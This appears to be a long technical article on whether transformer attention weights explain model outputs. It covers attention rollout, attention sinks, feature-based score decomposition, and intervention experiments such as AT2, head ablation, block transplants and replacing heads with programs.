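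Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and called the rest effective attention. In the example, effective attention is (0, 0.2, 0.4) for both sets of weights. In BERT, removing that part eliminated the peak on the separator in the middle layers, which fits the finding that the separator contributes little.

But effective attention doesn't record what the head did. With weights of (0, 1, 0), the whole output comes from the token with value 1, but the effective attention is again (0, 0.2, 0.4), which gives the token with value 2 the larger weight. Effective weights also don't have to sum to 1, and some can be negative.

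Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, changed the calculation so that the weights always sum to 1. The corrected weights can still be negative, which makes them harder to read as shares, although Naim and Asher claim they never are. For the values 0, 1 and 2 and original weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. They also report that replacing one set of corrected weights with another shifts the model's predictions. This supports a causal role for the weights, but it doesn't mean they show which words mattered.

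Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, raised a different objection to the proof. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, but the proof allows weights that no queries and keys of the given size could produce. If keys have 64 entries, the table of scores for a text has a rank of at most 64, so every row is a combination of the same 64 or fewer rows. For each of a set of film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights. All of them required scores of a higher rank than the head could produce.

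This gives a mathematical form to Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that Jain and Wallace inserted weights by hand. It isn't conclusive, because the alternatives were random and a more careful search might find some that the head can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the weights can still be non-unique and suggest longer value vectors as a remedy. When the vectors had 512 entries instead of 64, a trained classifier's weights were unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens, and accuracy on ten classification tasks didn't fall.

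I think non-uniqueness is a smaller problem than it sounds for anyone who has the actual weights. A sum of 5 can come from 2 + 3 or 1 + 4, but someone who can see the terms knows which it was. Because of the proof, though, we can't infer that different weights would have led to a different output.

### Vectors that already contain other words

A heat map labels each weight with a word from the text. In the first layer this is accurate, because each vector represents one token and its position. In later layers, the vector at "bank" may also contain information from "river", so a head that puts weight on "bank" could be using information from either word.

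Brunner and colleagues estimated how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They measured how strongly the vector at each position changes in response to small changes in each input token, and expressed each token's effect as a share of the total. The median share of the position's own token was 30.6 percent after one layer, 14.4 percent after six and 10.7 percent after all twelve. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so equal shares would have been below 2 percent. In the last two layers, the position's own token still had the largest share in about 70 percent of cases. The word shown for a position on a heat map is therefore usually the best single label for its vector, but it accounts for only a small part of what the vector depends on.

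Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace weights back to the input, called attention rollout.

1. Average the weights of all heads in a layer into one table W.
2. Account for the running vector, to which each layer only adds, by computing A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I gives each position full weight on itself.
3. Multiply the tables of all the layers. The product gives each input token's share at each position.

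A two-layer model might process "the river bank flooded" with the following weights. In the first layer, "bank" gives 0.8 of its weight to "river" and 0.2 to itself, while "flooded" gives all its weight to itself. In the second, "flooded" gives 0.9 to "bank" and 0.1 to itself. Step 2 changes the first-layer weights for "bank" to 0.4 on "river" and 0.6 on itself, and the second-layer weights for "flooded" to 0.45 on "bank" and 0.55 on itself. Rollout therefore attributes 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 of "flooded" to "river", 0.27 to "bank" and 0.55 to itself, even though "flooded" gave no weight to "river" in either layer.

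Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token. The strength of a chain of weights is then its smallest weight, so the connection from "river" to "flooded" has a strength of 0.4 instead of 0.18.

They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that had to choose between a singular and a plural verb after beginnings such as "the key to the cabinets". They compared each method's ranking of the words with the effect of blanking out one word at a time. The table gives the average rank correlation by layer. The two methods use the weights of all layers up to the one listed, while the raw weights come from that layer alone.

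| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout is much better than raw weights. But the first layer's raw weights do almost as well, probably because its vectors haven't mixed yet. None of the methods worked on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT trained to judge the tone of film reviews. Their correlations with gradients in the last layer were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

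Rollout makes several assumptions that the earlier findings contradict. It treats a weight as a share of information, whatever the length or direction of the value, and it counts all heads equally. It also assumes that feed-forward layers leave the shares unchanged and that half of each new vector comes from the running vector, though the real proportion depends on the lengths of the two parts. Because rollout uses only weights, it gives the same map whichever answer is being explained. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proposes using gradients to produce a separate map for each answer. The paper also criticizes the tests of rollout for comparing it only with raw weights and for relying on measures of importance that come from the model itself.

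A model that generates text left to right causes another problem, because fewer positions can draw on later tokens than on earlier ones. Suppose three tokens each spread their weight evenly over all the tokens they can see. After two layers, rollout attributes 0.32 of the third position to the first token and 0.24 to the second, although the weights were even in both layers. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of visible tokens before using rollout on such models.

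### Large weights on the first token

In models that write text, many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is often only a marker for the beginning of the text. Such a token is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements from a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7 percent of the weight on average and 83 percent in one layer. Someone reading these weights might conclude that the model's output depends mostly on how the text begins.

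The most common explanation is that a head sometimes has nothing useful to add. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so the head can't give every token a weight near zero. Instead, it can put the weight on a token with a very short value vector, which makes its output close to zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes this as a "do nothing" operation, and tests it by checking the size of the sink's value and by intervening in the model. Researchers suggested the same explanation for BERT's separator in 2019, and Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements support it.

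Dropping a sink can still do great damage. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, a model that deletes its oldest tokens to save memory breaks down once it deletes the first few. This can happen because the remaining weights are rescaled. If the sink has a weight of 0.90 and a value of zero, and two other tokens have weights of 0.06 and 0.04, removing the sink raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4 and makes the head's output ten times as large. A test that deletes a token and rescales the rest, as Serrano and Smith's did, would rank the sink as very important even though it added nothing to the output. The sink's large weight does show that the head is adding little at this position.

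*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why the first token usually takes this role. Every later token can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so attention never adds information from other tokens to its vector. If every text starts with the same marker, that vector is the same in every text.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports the explanation based on the softmax. It proves that a softmax model must form a sink to reach a low loss on a task where a head should act only when a trigger appears. A model whose weights don't have to sum to 1 doesn't need one. The proof covers only this task, and large models may form sinks for other reasons too.

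Massive activations, which are extremely large entries in the running vectors of a few tokens, now seem unlikely to fully explain sinks. Some researchers had attributed sinks to them, but *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a model change that removed the massive activations and left the sinks in place.

Sinks can also appear away from the beginning of a text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text step by step instead of writing it left to right. In these models, sinks move around, often falling on blank spaces or on placeholders for words still to come, and consistently have the shortest vectors. These findings fit the "do nothing" explanation better than one based only on position.

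Not every sink can be ignored, though. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of models that process both images and text, which found that the sink holds information about the input as a whole and affects what the model writes. Researchers have to check whether a sink is empty in the particular model they are studying.

Developers can give a head another way to do nothing. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use a learned number in the softmax, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses the same method and writes it as

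αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

where b is the learned number for the head, and the sum covers the visible tokens as usual. The extra term works like a token that absorbs weight but has no value. With two tokens whose scores are 0 and with b = 3, each token gets a weight of 0.045, so the weights sum to only 0.09.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying the ordinary weights by a gate:

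g = σ(log Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ) − b)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the example, g is 0.09, and the ordinary weights of 0.5 become 0.045. The gate reduces all the weights by the same factor and leaves their ranking alone.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* instead multiplies the head's finished output by a gate that the model computes from the current token. The gate removed the sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the first token's average weight fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, distinguishes designs like these, which give the head an explicit alternative to the sink, from those that remove the cause of sinks by changing the softmax or the training.

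Heat maps are easier to read with sinks removed, but they are still incomplete. In a model with output gates, a head can put a weight of 0.9 on "river" and then multiply its output by 0.01. The map would highlight "river" strongly even though almost nothing from that word reached the next layer.

### Why a query matches a key

A large weight on a token also doesn't show why the head attended to it. If a head puts its weight on "sat" after a second "cat", it may have matched the "cat" before "sat", the grammar of the sentence or the topic.

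Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Anthropic's earlier method traced an output back through a model's features but treated the attention weights as fixed. A feature is a direction in the running vector that corresponds to a recognizable property of the text, such as a word, a topic or a grammatical role. Researchers find features by training a separate network to rebuild the model's vectors from a few active features.

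The score between two positions is a dot product, so it splits into separate terms. If the running vector at the query's position is Σₘ aₘfₘ and the one at the key's position is Σₙ bₙfₙ, then the score is

sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ aₘbₙ (fₘW_Q) · (fₙW_K) / √dₖ

where aₘ and bₙ are the strengths of the features, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to one pair of features. For the induction head at the second "cat", a score of 10 for "sat" might break down like this:

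| Feature at the second "cat" | Feature at "sat" | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The word is "cat" | The previous word was "cat" | 7 |
| The word is a noun | The word is a verb | 2 |
| The text is about pets | The text is about pets | 1 |
| Sum | | 10 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the method can distinguish cases that have the same attention weight. If the 7 belonged to the topic instead, the weight would be the same, but the head would behave quite differently in a text where "cat" had appeared next to another verb.

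The features never rebuild the vectors exactly, so the breakdown leaves part of each score unexplained, and people have to work out what each feature represents. With 50 active features at each position, a single score has 2,500 terms. The weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. A score of 10 gets less than 5 percent of the weight if another token scores 13 or more. Explaining a large weight therefore also requires explaining why the other tokens scored lower.

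### What the feed-forward layers do with the result

Knowing exactly what each token contributed to an attention layer would not fully explain the model's output, because a feed-forward layer comes next. That layer sets negative entries to zero, so the effect of one token's contribution can depend on another's.

Suppose one entry in the layer's intermediate vector is max(0, a + b − 1), where one head supplies a = 0.8 from "river" and another supplies b = 0.7 from "flooded". The entry is 0.5. Removing either contribution would make it 0, so the whole effect depends on each word, and there is no correct way to divide the 0.5 between them. If a were 0.4 and b were 0.5, this entry would be 0 even though both heads contributed to its input.

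The model can also produce a word that isn't in the text. After "The capital of France is", heads may put their weight on "France", but "Paris" has no position that could receive weight. The model learned the connection between the two in training and stores it in the feed-forward layers and in the matrices that produce the values. A map of the attention weights can show at most that the model used "France".

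Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, found that a model can learn to tell useful contributions from useless ones after attention has weighted them. They multiplied each product of weight and value by a gate that the model learned from the query and the key. In a test of choosing evidence for questions, the gate averaged 0.89 for passages that contained the evidence and about 0.5 for distracting ones, so the model had learned to pass on less from passages that didn't help the prediction. This improved the ranking of the right passages only slightly, from a score of 0.911 to 0.914 out of a maximum of 1.

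### A failed attempt to read the heads

In *LLMs Explain't* (January 2026), Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues published a post-mortem of their own attempt to interpret attention heads. They wanted to know how language models represent abstraction, for example whether a head connects "Labradoodle" with "dog". Following the usual procedure, they plotted the weights of every layer and head, treated the largest as relations between words, and compared these with known linguistic relations. They also averaged the weights over heads and layers, as other researchers had done.

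Attention weights in deeper layers could not be read as relations between words because, by the middle layers, the vector at a position had become much less similar to the word's initial vector. Abdelhalim and colleagues attribute this to the mixing in the attention layers and to the feed-forward and normalization layers between them, which change the vectors nonlinearly.

Whether a map makes linguistic sense is also a poor test of it. Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the word vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, but the maps still looked linguistically structured. If a map looks convincing even after such changes, its appearance is no evidence that the head has found a real relation.

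The post-mortem gives no figures for these attention tests, so it's hard to tell how closely the disturbed maps resembled the originals. Its conclusion that deeper vectors no longer correspond to words is also too strong. Brunner and colleagues also found that BERT's vectors move away from their starting points, but a simple learned conversion could still identify 93 percent of the tokens from the last layer. The vectors still contain the word's identity in a changed form, mixed with a lot of information from other words. A researcher therefore can't assume that a weight on a position is a weight on its word, but can test how much of the word's identity remains there.

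The post-mortem covers only conclusions drawn from looking at attention weights. Researchers identified the role of induction heads partly by switching them off. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a broader move in the field from viewing heads to intervening on them.

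## What happens when the text or the attention is changed

Both sides of the dispute over attention weights accept interventions as a test, in which researchers change something and measure the effect on the output. Jain and Wallace shuffled a classifier's weights, Serrano and Smith removed the item with the largest weight, and Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to use different weights. They disagreed mostly about which changes were fair. Newer experiments intervene on language models that write text.

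To find which part of the text influenced an output, researchers remove words or sentences and check whether the model gives the same answer. To find which part of the model carried that influence, they leave the text alone and change a head or a layer. The two results can differ. A heat map that links "bank" to "river" may well highlight the word that decides its meaning, even if the head on display did nothing to pass that influence on.

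### Predicting the effect of removing text

Removing pieces of a long text one at a time is slow because the model has to process the rest again after each removal. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested whether attention weights could predict the effects of these removals. Their method, AT2, learns from removals on a set of training texts and then needs none for new texts.

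1. Give the model a text and record the sentence it writes in response.
2. Hide a random half, on average, of the text's tokens by blocking all attention to them in every layer. Compute the probability that the model would still write the same sentence. Repeat this 32 times with different tokens hidden.
3. For each head h in each layer l, add up the weight it gave to a piece of text s in the original run, averaged over the tokens of the response. This gives Aₗₕ(s).
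4. Score the piece as τ(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ Aₗₕ(s), where θₗₕ is one learned coefficient for each head.
5. Adjust the coefficients, over 2,000 training texts, until the summed scores of the visible pieces correlate as well as possible with the model's log-odds of writing the sentence.

AT2 needs only steps 3 and 4 for a new text. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients, which stay the same for every text.

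The coefficients all start out equal, which is the same as averaging the weights over all heads. Training then raises the coefficients of heads whose weights help predict the effect of a removal. For example, a model might have two heads, with learned coefficients of 2 and 0.1.

| Piece of text | Weight, head A | Weight, head B | Plain average | AT2 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
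| Sentence 2 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The plain average ranks sentence 2 above sentence 1 because head B gives sentence 2 a lot of weight. AT2 ranks sentence 1 higher because it learned from other texts that head B's weights are a poor guide to what the response depends on.

Real heads differ in this way too. In one example, the model Phi-3.5-mini was given a text about an American football game and wrote that a kicker made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on those three numbers in the text, while heads in layers 6 and 25 put high weights on words with no apparent connection to the answer. The average weight over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary word.

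### How well the prediction works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged the scores by two measures. The top-5 drop asks whether a method finds the most important pieces:

drop = log p(response | full text) − log p(response | text without the five highest-scoring pieces)

If removing those five pieces lowers the probability of the response from 0.2 to 0.02, the log probability drops by log 10, or about 2.3. A larger drop means the method picked pieces that the response depended on more.

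The other measure, the linear datamodeling score, covers all the pieces. Random sets of pieces are removed many times, and the summed scores of the remaining pieces are used to predict the probability after each removal. The measure is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities, so it equals 1 when a method ranks the removals in the correct order.

AT2 was tested on two models of about 8 and 4 billion parameters, which summarized news and answered questions, and on a third model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the third model, the pieces included sentences of its own reasoning. AT2 did better than both plain averaging and gradients throughout, and came close to a method that fits a separate set of scores to each text by repeatedly removing parts of it.

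The gain over plain averaging was especially clear for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did badly. AT2 did about as well when it learned from a general collection of instructions as when it learned from the task it was tested on, and coefficients learned on single tokens worked for whole sentences. The coefficients therefore probably don't just fit quirks of the training texts.

Learning the coefficients takes 64,000 runs of the model, 32 for each of 2,000 texts. After that, scoring a text takes less than half the time of one run, even if the software hasn't stored the attention weights and AT2 has to compute them again. Repeated removal needs at least 32 runs per response to reach similar quality, so AT2 takes less computation in total after roughly 2,000 responses.

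The scores also helped a model answer questions that required combining two passages from a larger set. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest scores and had the model answer again. Its answers improved more than when the researchers chose passages by plain averaging or by 32 removals per question.

### What the result concedes to each side

The success of AT2 supports the defenders of attention weights. A simple weighted sum of a language model's attention weights predicts fairly well what happens when parts of the text are removed. The 2019 results on recurrent classifiers therefore don't carry over to every use of attention in a transformer.

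Critics can point out that the weights were not enough on their own. Looking at a single head, or at the average, doesn't show which heads are reliable, and AT2 identifies those heads only by running the removals that critics had recommended. The useful heads also differ between models. In Phi-3.5-mini the large coefficients cluster in the middle layers, while in the other two models they are spread more evenly, so there is no general rule such as "look at the last layer".

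A high coefficient also doesn't mean that the head carried the information, because the head may just attend to the same words as another head that did. AT2 estimates how much each part of the text affected the output, but it doesn't show which heads carried the information.

AT2 adds its scores together, so it can't represent pieces that depend on each other. Suppose two sentences both state the answer, and the model gives the response with a probability of 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if neither is. The best additive prediction gives each sentence an effect of 0.4, although removing only one of them changes nothing. Random removals still show that both sentences matter.

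Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention shapes the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the one the model picks. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the heads have probably drawn on words relevant to both, so the weights don't reflect only the choice of "cat". Finally, a sentence can influence a response without supporting it, so a user who treats the highest-scoring sentence as a citation still has to check that it supports the response.

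### Removing a block and transplanting its output

Zeng and colleagues looked for the part of a hybrid model that carries the influence. In each prompt, they listed eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value that went with one of the words.

To find where the lookup happens, they cut off the later layers and had the rest of the model choose among the eight values. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, did no better than chance when they cut it anywhere before layer 19, a softmax layer. When they kept layer 19, it regained two thirds of the full model's advantage over chance. They then tested the block of three linear-attention layers just before layer 19 by setting its attention output to zero.

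| Measure | Whole model | Block removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of layer 19 on the right entry | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Lead of the right answer over a wrong one, before the softmax | 23.8 | 11.6 |
| Correct answers | 100% | 100% |

With the block removed, the model still answered every question correctly, because two later softmax layers, 23 and 27, found the right entry independently. Someone looking only at a heat map of layer 19 would wrongly conclude that the model had not used that entry. The model was less confident in its answers, and its accuracy fell to 76 percent when the prompts were worded differently.

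Removing the block had little effect, so Zeng and colleagues also tried copying its output between two prompts. Both prompts contained the same eight pairs, but the first asked about "banana" and the second about "ginger". When the block's output at the last position was copied from the first prompt into the second, the model answered the second prompt with the value for "banana" in 97 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the wording. Layer 19 also moved its attention weight to the "banana" entry. Copying any other block's output had no effect.

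The removal and transplant results are consistent. The block's signal about which entry to find is strong enough to direct all the later lookups, but weaker signals from other blocks are enough when the block is removed. A transplant can therefore show that a part is able to determine the answer even when removal shows that the model works without it.

Further tests showed that, in these models, the linear layers carry the information about which entry to look up, and the softmax layers retrieve it. A lookup compares a query with keys, so Zeng and colleagues computed the attention weights with either the query or the keys taken from the damaged model. The right entry still got the largest weight every time with damaged keys, but only about half the time with a damaged query. Copying just the block's fixed-size state from one prompt to the other, before the last token, also redirected the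 answer in 99 percent of cases.

The backup varies by model. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct after the blocks that direct the lookup were removed, and the percentage that a transplant redirected. In the two largest models, several blocks direct the lookup together, and the tests removed or transplanted them as a group.

| Model | Correct after removal | Redirected by transplant |
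| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 41 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34 | 75 |

The 92 percent for Qwen3.5-9B is the average over three ways of writing the prompt. Judging by removal alone, the block would seem essential in the smallest model and useless in the 27-billion-parameter one, but a transplant redirected nearly all answers in both. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the last model in the table has 35 billion parameters and lost most of its accuracy. Unlike the others, it uses only 3 billion of its parameters for any one token.

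In IBM's Granite 4.0 with 7 billion parameters, by contrast, the attention weights moved but the answer rarely changed. This model looks up the entry in two softmax layers. When Zeng and colleagues transplanted the block before the first of these, 0.80 of that layer's attention weight moved to the other entry, but the answer changed in only 3 to 6 percent of cases, because the later layer still used the original query. Transplanting the blocks before both layers changed the answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases.

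A large weight on an entry can therefore be neither necessary for an answer nor enough to produce it. But when the prompt was unchanged, the weights at the reading layer did indicate the right entry. Someone who knew which layer to look at would have drawn the right conclusion about the text, but would have underestimated how many other layers could have done the same job.

### Raising the weight on function words

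If attention weights determine what a model uses, raising the weight on useful words should improve its predictions. Dangal and Shakya tried this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They started from the idea that function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, help carry context across a sentence. They added a constant δ, of up to 2, to the score of each such token in every head before the softmax.

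With δ = 2, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16 percent in one model and 24 percent in another. The effects on degradation, the paper's term for a decline with distance, were small and inconsistent.

| Model | Runs with different random samples | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 10 | No reliable change |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at longer ones |
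| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2 | No reliable change |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than controlling it. They suggest that function words help through the information in their vectors, whatever weight they receive. In support, they report that adding commas at likely clause boundaries did less harm than adding random words at random places, and that in the largest model the commas moved the correct word thousands of places up the ranking. Adding a comma gives the model another vector to compute, while raising a weight only makes more use of an existing one. But the commas and random words went into different places, so position may explain part of the benefit.

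The experiment is a weak test of the general claim. All the models are small, and none was trained to follow instructions. The check that the weights had risen covered only tokens five places back, but the most important null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The rise is also surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so within a single head a token's weight would rise by only a fifth if function words already held about 80 percent of the weight. The paper's only formula for degradation measures how attention weights fall with distance, so it's unclear how much we can learn about predictions from the effects in the table.

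Another experiment had models recall a name from a text with three competing names. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name first in 84.0 percent of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5 percent. Llama's weights fall more steeply with distance, so if weights matter, it should do worse, as it did. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless count this result as evidence against attention. Better evidence for their view is that both models improved as the name moved further away, even though the average weight on distant tokens fell. But the spacing between the names also changed, which may explain the improvement.

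The result shows that putting more weight on a helpful kind of word does not always help. It is weaker evidence about the effect of moving weight to the specific word a prediction needs, because every comma and every "the" got the same bonus in every head.

### When a model uses a forbidden word

A model sometimes obeys an instruction such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'" and sometimes doesn't, so the two cases can be compared. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious word. The model broke the instruction in 5 percent of samples when it was unlikely to say the word without the instruction, and in 44 percent when it was very likely to.

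One plausible explanation is that naming the forbidden word draws the model's attention to it. If so, the attention weight on that word should be higher when the model fails. For questions where the word was very likely, the average weights at the point of answering were as follows.

| Part of the prompt | Instruction broken | Instruction obeyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The forbidden word | 0.011 | 0.012 |
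| "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| The question | 0.211 | 0.213 |

The weights hardly differ between failures and successes. The forbidden word received more weight than "Do not" in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes, so this pattern doesn't explain the failures. An earlier version of the paper hadn't measured how often its signs of failure also appeared in successes. Rana later corrected this and several other errors, and reran all the experiments.

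The instruction's effect on the output did differ. When the word was very likely, the instruction lowered its probability by 0.90 in successes and by 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a failure as a case where the word remained likely. In the last layer, the feed-forward part raised the word's score before the softmax more in failures than in successes (by 12.4 compared with 9.7), and attention lowered it less (by 0.8 compared with 1.2).

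Rana then replaced the running vector at the point of answering with the one from a run without the instruction. This made no difference in layers 0 to 17, but later layers could still get the instruction from other positions, so the result doesn't rule out a role for the early layers. In successes, the replacement raised the word's probability by 0.24 in the second-to-last layer and by 0.38 in the last. The last-layer figure is true by construction, since no later layer can change the answer. In failures, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so in those cases the instruction had made the word more likely.

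Replacing the output of a single attention layer changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no one layer's attention at this position accounts for most of the effect, although several layers together might. The weights in the table are averages over all heads. A few heads could behave quite differently in failures without changing the average, and AT2 shows how much information averaging can lose. The study covers only one model, so it is best taken as a reason for caution about average weights and about explanations that nobody has checked against cases where nothing went wrong.

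### Switching off heads that respond to evidence

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for single heads that respond to the balance of evidence when nothing else in the wording differs. They gave Pythia-410M, a model with 384 heads, a string of 200 letters with either 50 B's and 150 C's or the reverse. They then measured how far the change in the counts shifted the model's preference between two unrelated answer words, neither of which was correct.

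They scored sets of up to 12 heads with two interventions at the last position of the prompt. One sets the heads' outputs to zero and measures how much of the shift disappears:

share removed = 1 − |shift without the heads| / |normal shift|

The other test replaces the heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the opposite counts, and measures how closely this reproduces the normal shift. A perfect score on either test is 1. Li and colleagues used both because zeroing a head may just disrupt the model, while replacing its output can show that the head moves the answer in the expected direction.

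| Order of the letters | Heads | Share removed | Share reproduced | Removed by random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All B's first | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| All C's first | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

The random heads came from the same layers, so depth can't explain the difference. But the number of heads varied a lot with the order of the letters, and sets chosen for one order often worked badly for another. Li and colleagues evidently didn't find a single general mechanism for counting.

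For representative heads, they replaced the attention weights and the values separately. The table gives the share of the shift that each replacement reproduced.

| Order of the letters | Only the weights replaced | Only the values replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All B's first | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| All C's first | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alternating | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.18 | 0.85 |

In three of the four cases, what the head passed on mattered much more than its attention weights. A heat map of such a head would look nearly the same for both counts and do little to explain why the answer changed, as in the example of "the river bank" and "the savings bank". In the fourth case, where all the C's came first, the weights mattered slightly more, so this isn't a general rule either.

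Li and colleagues then tested the heads on sentences. The model read sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and had to answer whether more of them supported one state than the other. Every prompt mentioned the two states equally often, so counting the words "open" and "closed" didn't help. The model got 77.2 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Switching off eight heads selected only on strings of letters, with "yes" and "no" as the answer words, lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Switching off random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and switching off eight heads selected on sentences like these lowered it by 15.2.

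A loss of 8.2 points is about 30 percent of the model's lead over guessing, which is a lot for eight heads out of 384. The heads may weigh the reports, or they may just help the model output "yes" or "no", since both tasks used the same answer words. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, but it does show that heads found by intervening in one setting can affect decisions in another.

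### Replacing heads with short programs

If people understand what a head attends to, they should be able to write down the rule and use it in place of the head. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model examples of a head's weights on simple children's stories and had it write a short Python program to predict the weights from the text. Typical rules are to attend to the first token, the previous token, or a word with a certain grammatical role.

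They measured the match between a head and a program by the overlap of their weights:

overlap = Σ min(head's weight, program's weight) / Σ max(head's weight, program's weight)

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a program gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. For each head, Hayes and colleagues picked the best-matching program from the whole collection, and it was usually one written for a different head. The main text reports average overlaps of 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 for TinyLlama and 79 for Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower figures for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61 and 67 percent. The programs fitted BERT, which reads in both directions, much less well.

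A program that matches a head's attention pattern doesn't necessarily explain it, so the researchers put the programs into the models. Each program supplied the attention weights, and the values still came from the model. Replacing a quarter of the heads in the three left-to-right models, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent on average. On several sets of multiple-choice questions, accuracy held up until 30 to 40 percent of the heads had been replaced.

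Giving programs of the wrong type to the first 5 to 10 percent of heads was enough to raise perplexity by more than 1,000 percent. So attention weights in a language model are not interchangeable, unlike those in the film-review classifiers, which Jain and Wallace could shuffle with little effect. Switching the same heads off did much less damage than giving them the wrong weights. A head that normally attends to an attention sink adds almost nothing, and wrong weights probably make it add something large and irrelevant.

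The matching programs should also be compared with switching heads off, because any program would seem to work if the head it replaced was useless. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs kept perplexity lower than switching the heads off did. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or switched off. Hayes and colleagues infer that the heads they replaced first are largely sinks, which the model can do without. On the multiple-choice questions, the two methods gave nearly the same results until they were applied to half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama.

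The claim that programs capture the function of 30 to 40 percent of heads is therefore too generous, because much of what those heads did had almost no effect. The perplexity results still show that people can read and test the rules behind some heads' weights. Such a rule explains which tokens a head attends to, but to learn what the head contributes to a decision, a researcher would also need to understand its value vectors, which the experiment did not change.

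### How interventions can mislead

Every removal creates a situation the model didn't meet in training. Hiding half of a text's tokens leaves fragments no one would write, and setting a head's output to zero may put later layers in a state they never normally reach. When Zeng and colleagues removed the attention in Qwen3.5-9B's first block, correct lookups fell to almost nothing, but perplexity on ordinary text also rose from 10.6 to 1,059. The model had lost nearly all its abilities, so the failed lookups didn't show that the block was essential for finding entries in particular. When they replaced the block with a simple linear formula applied to each token separately, lookup accuracy returned to 100 percent. The lookup therefore needed the block's output in a usable form, but didn't need the block to combine information from different tokens.

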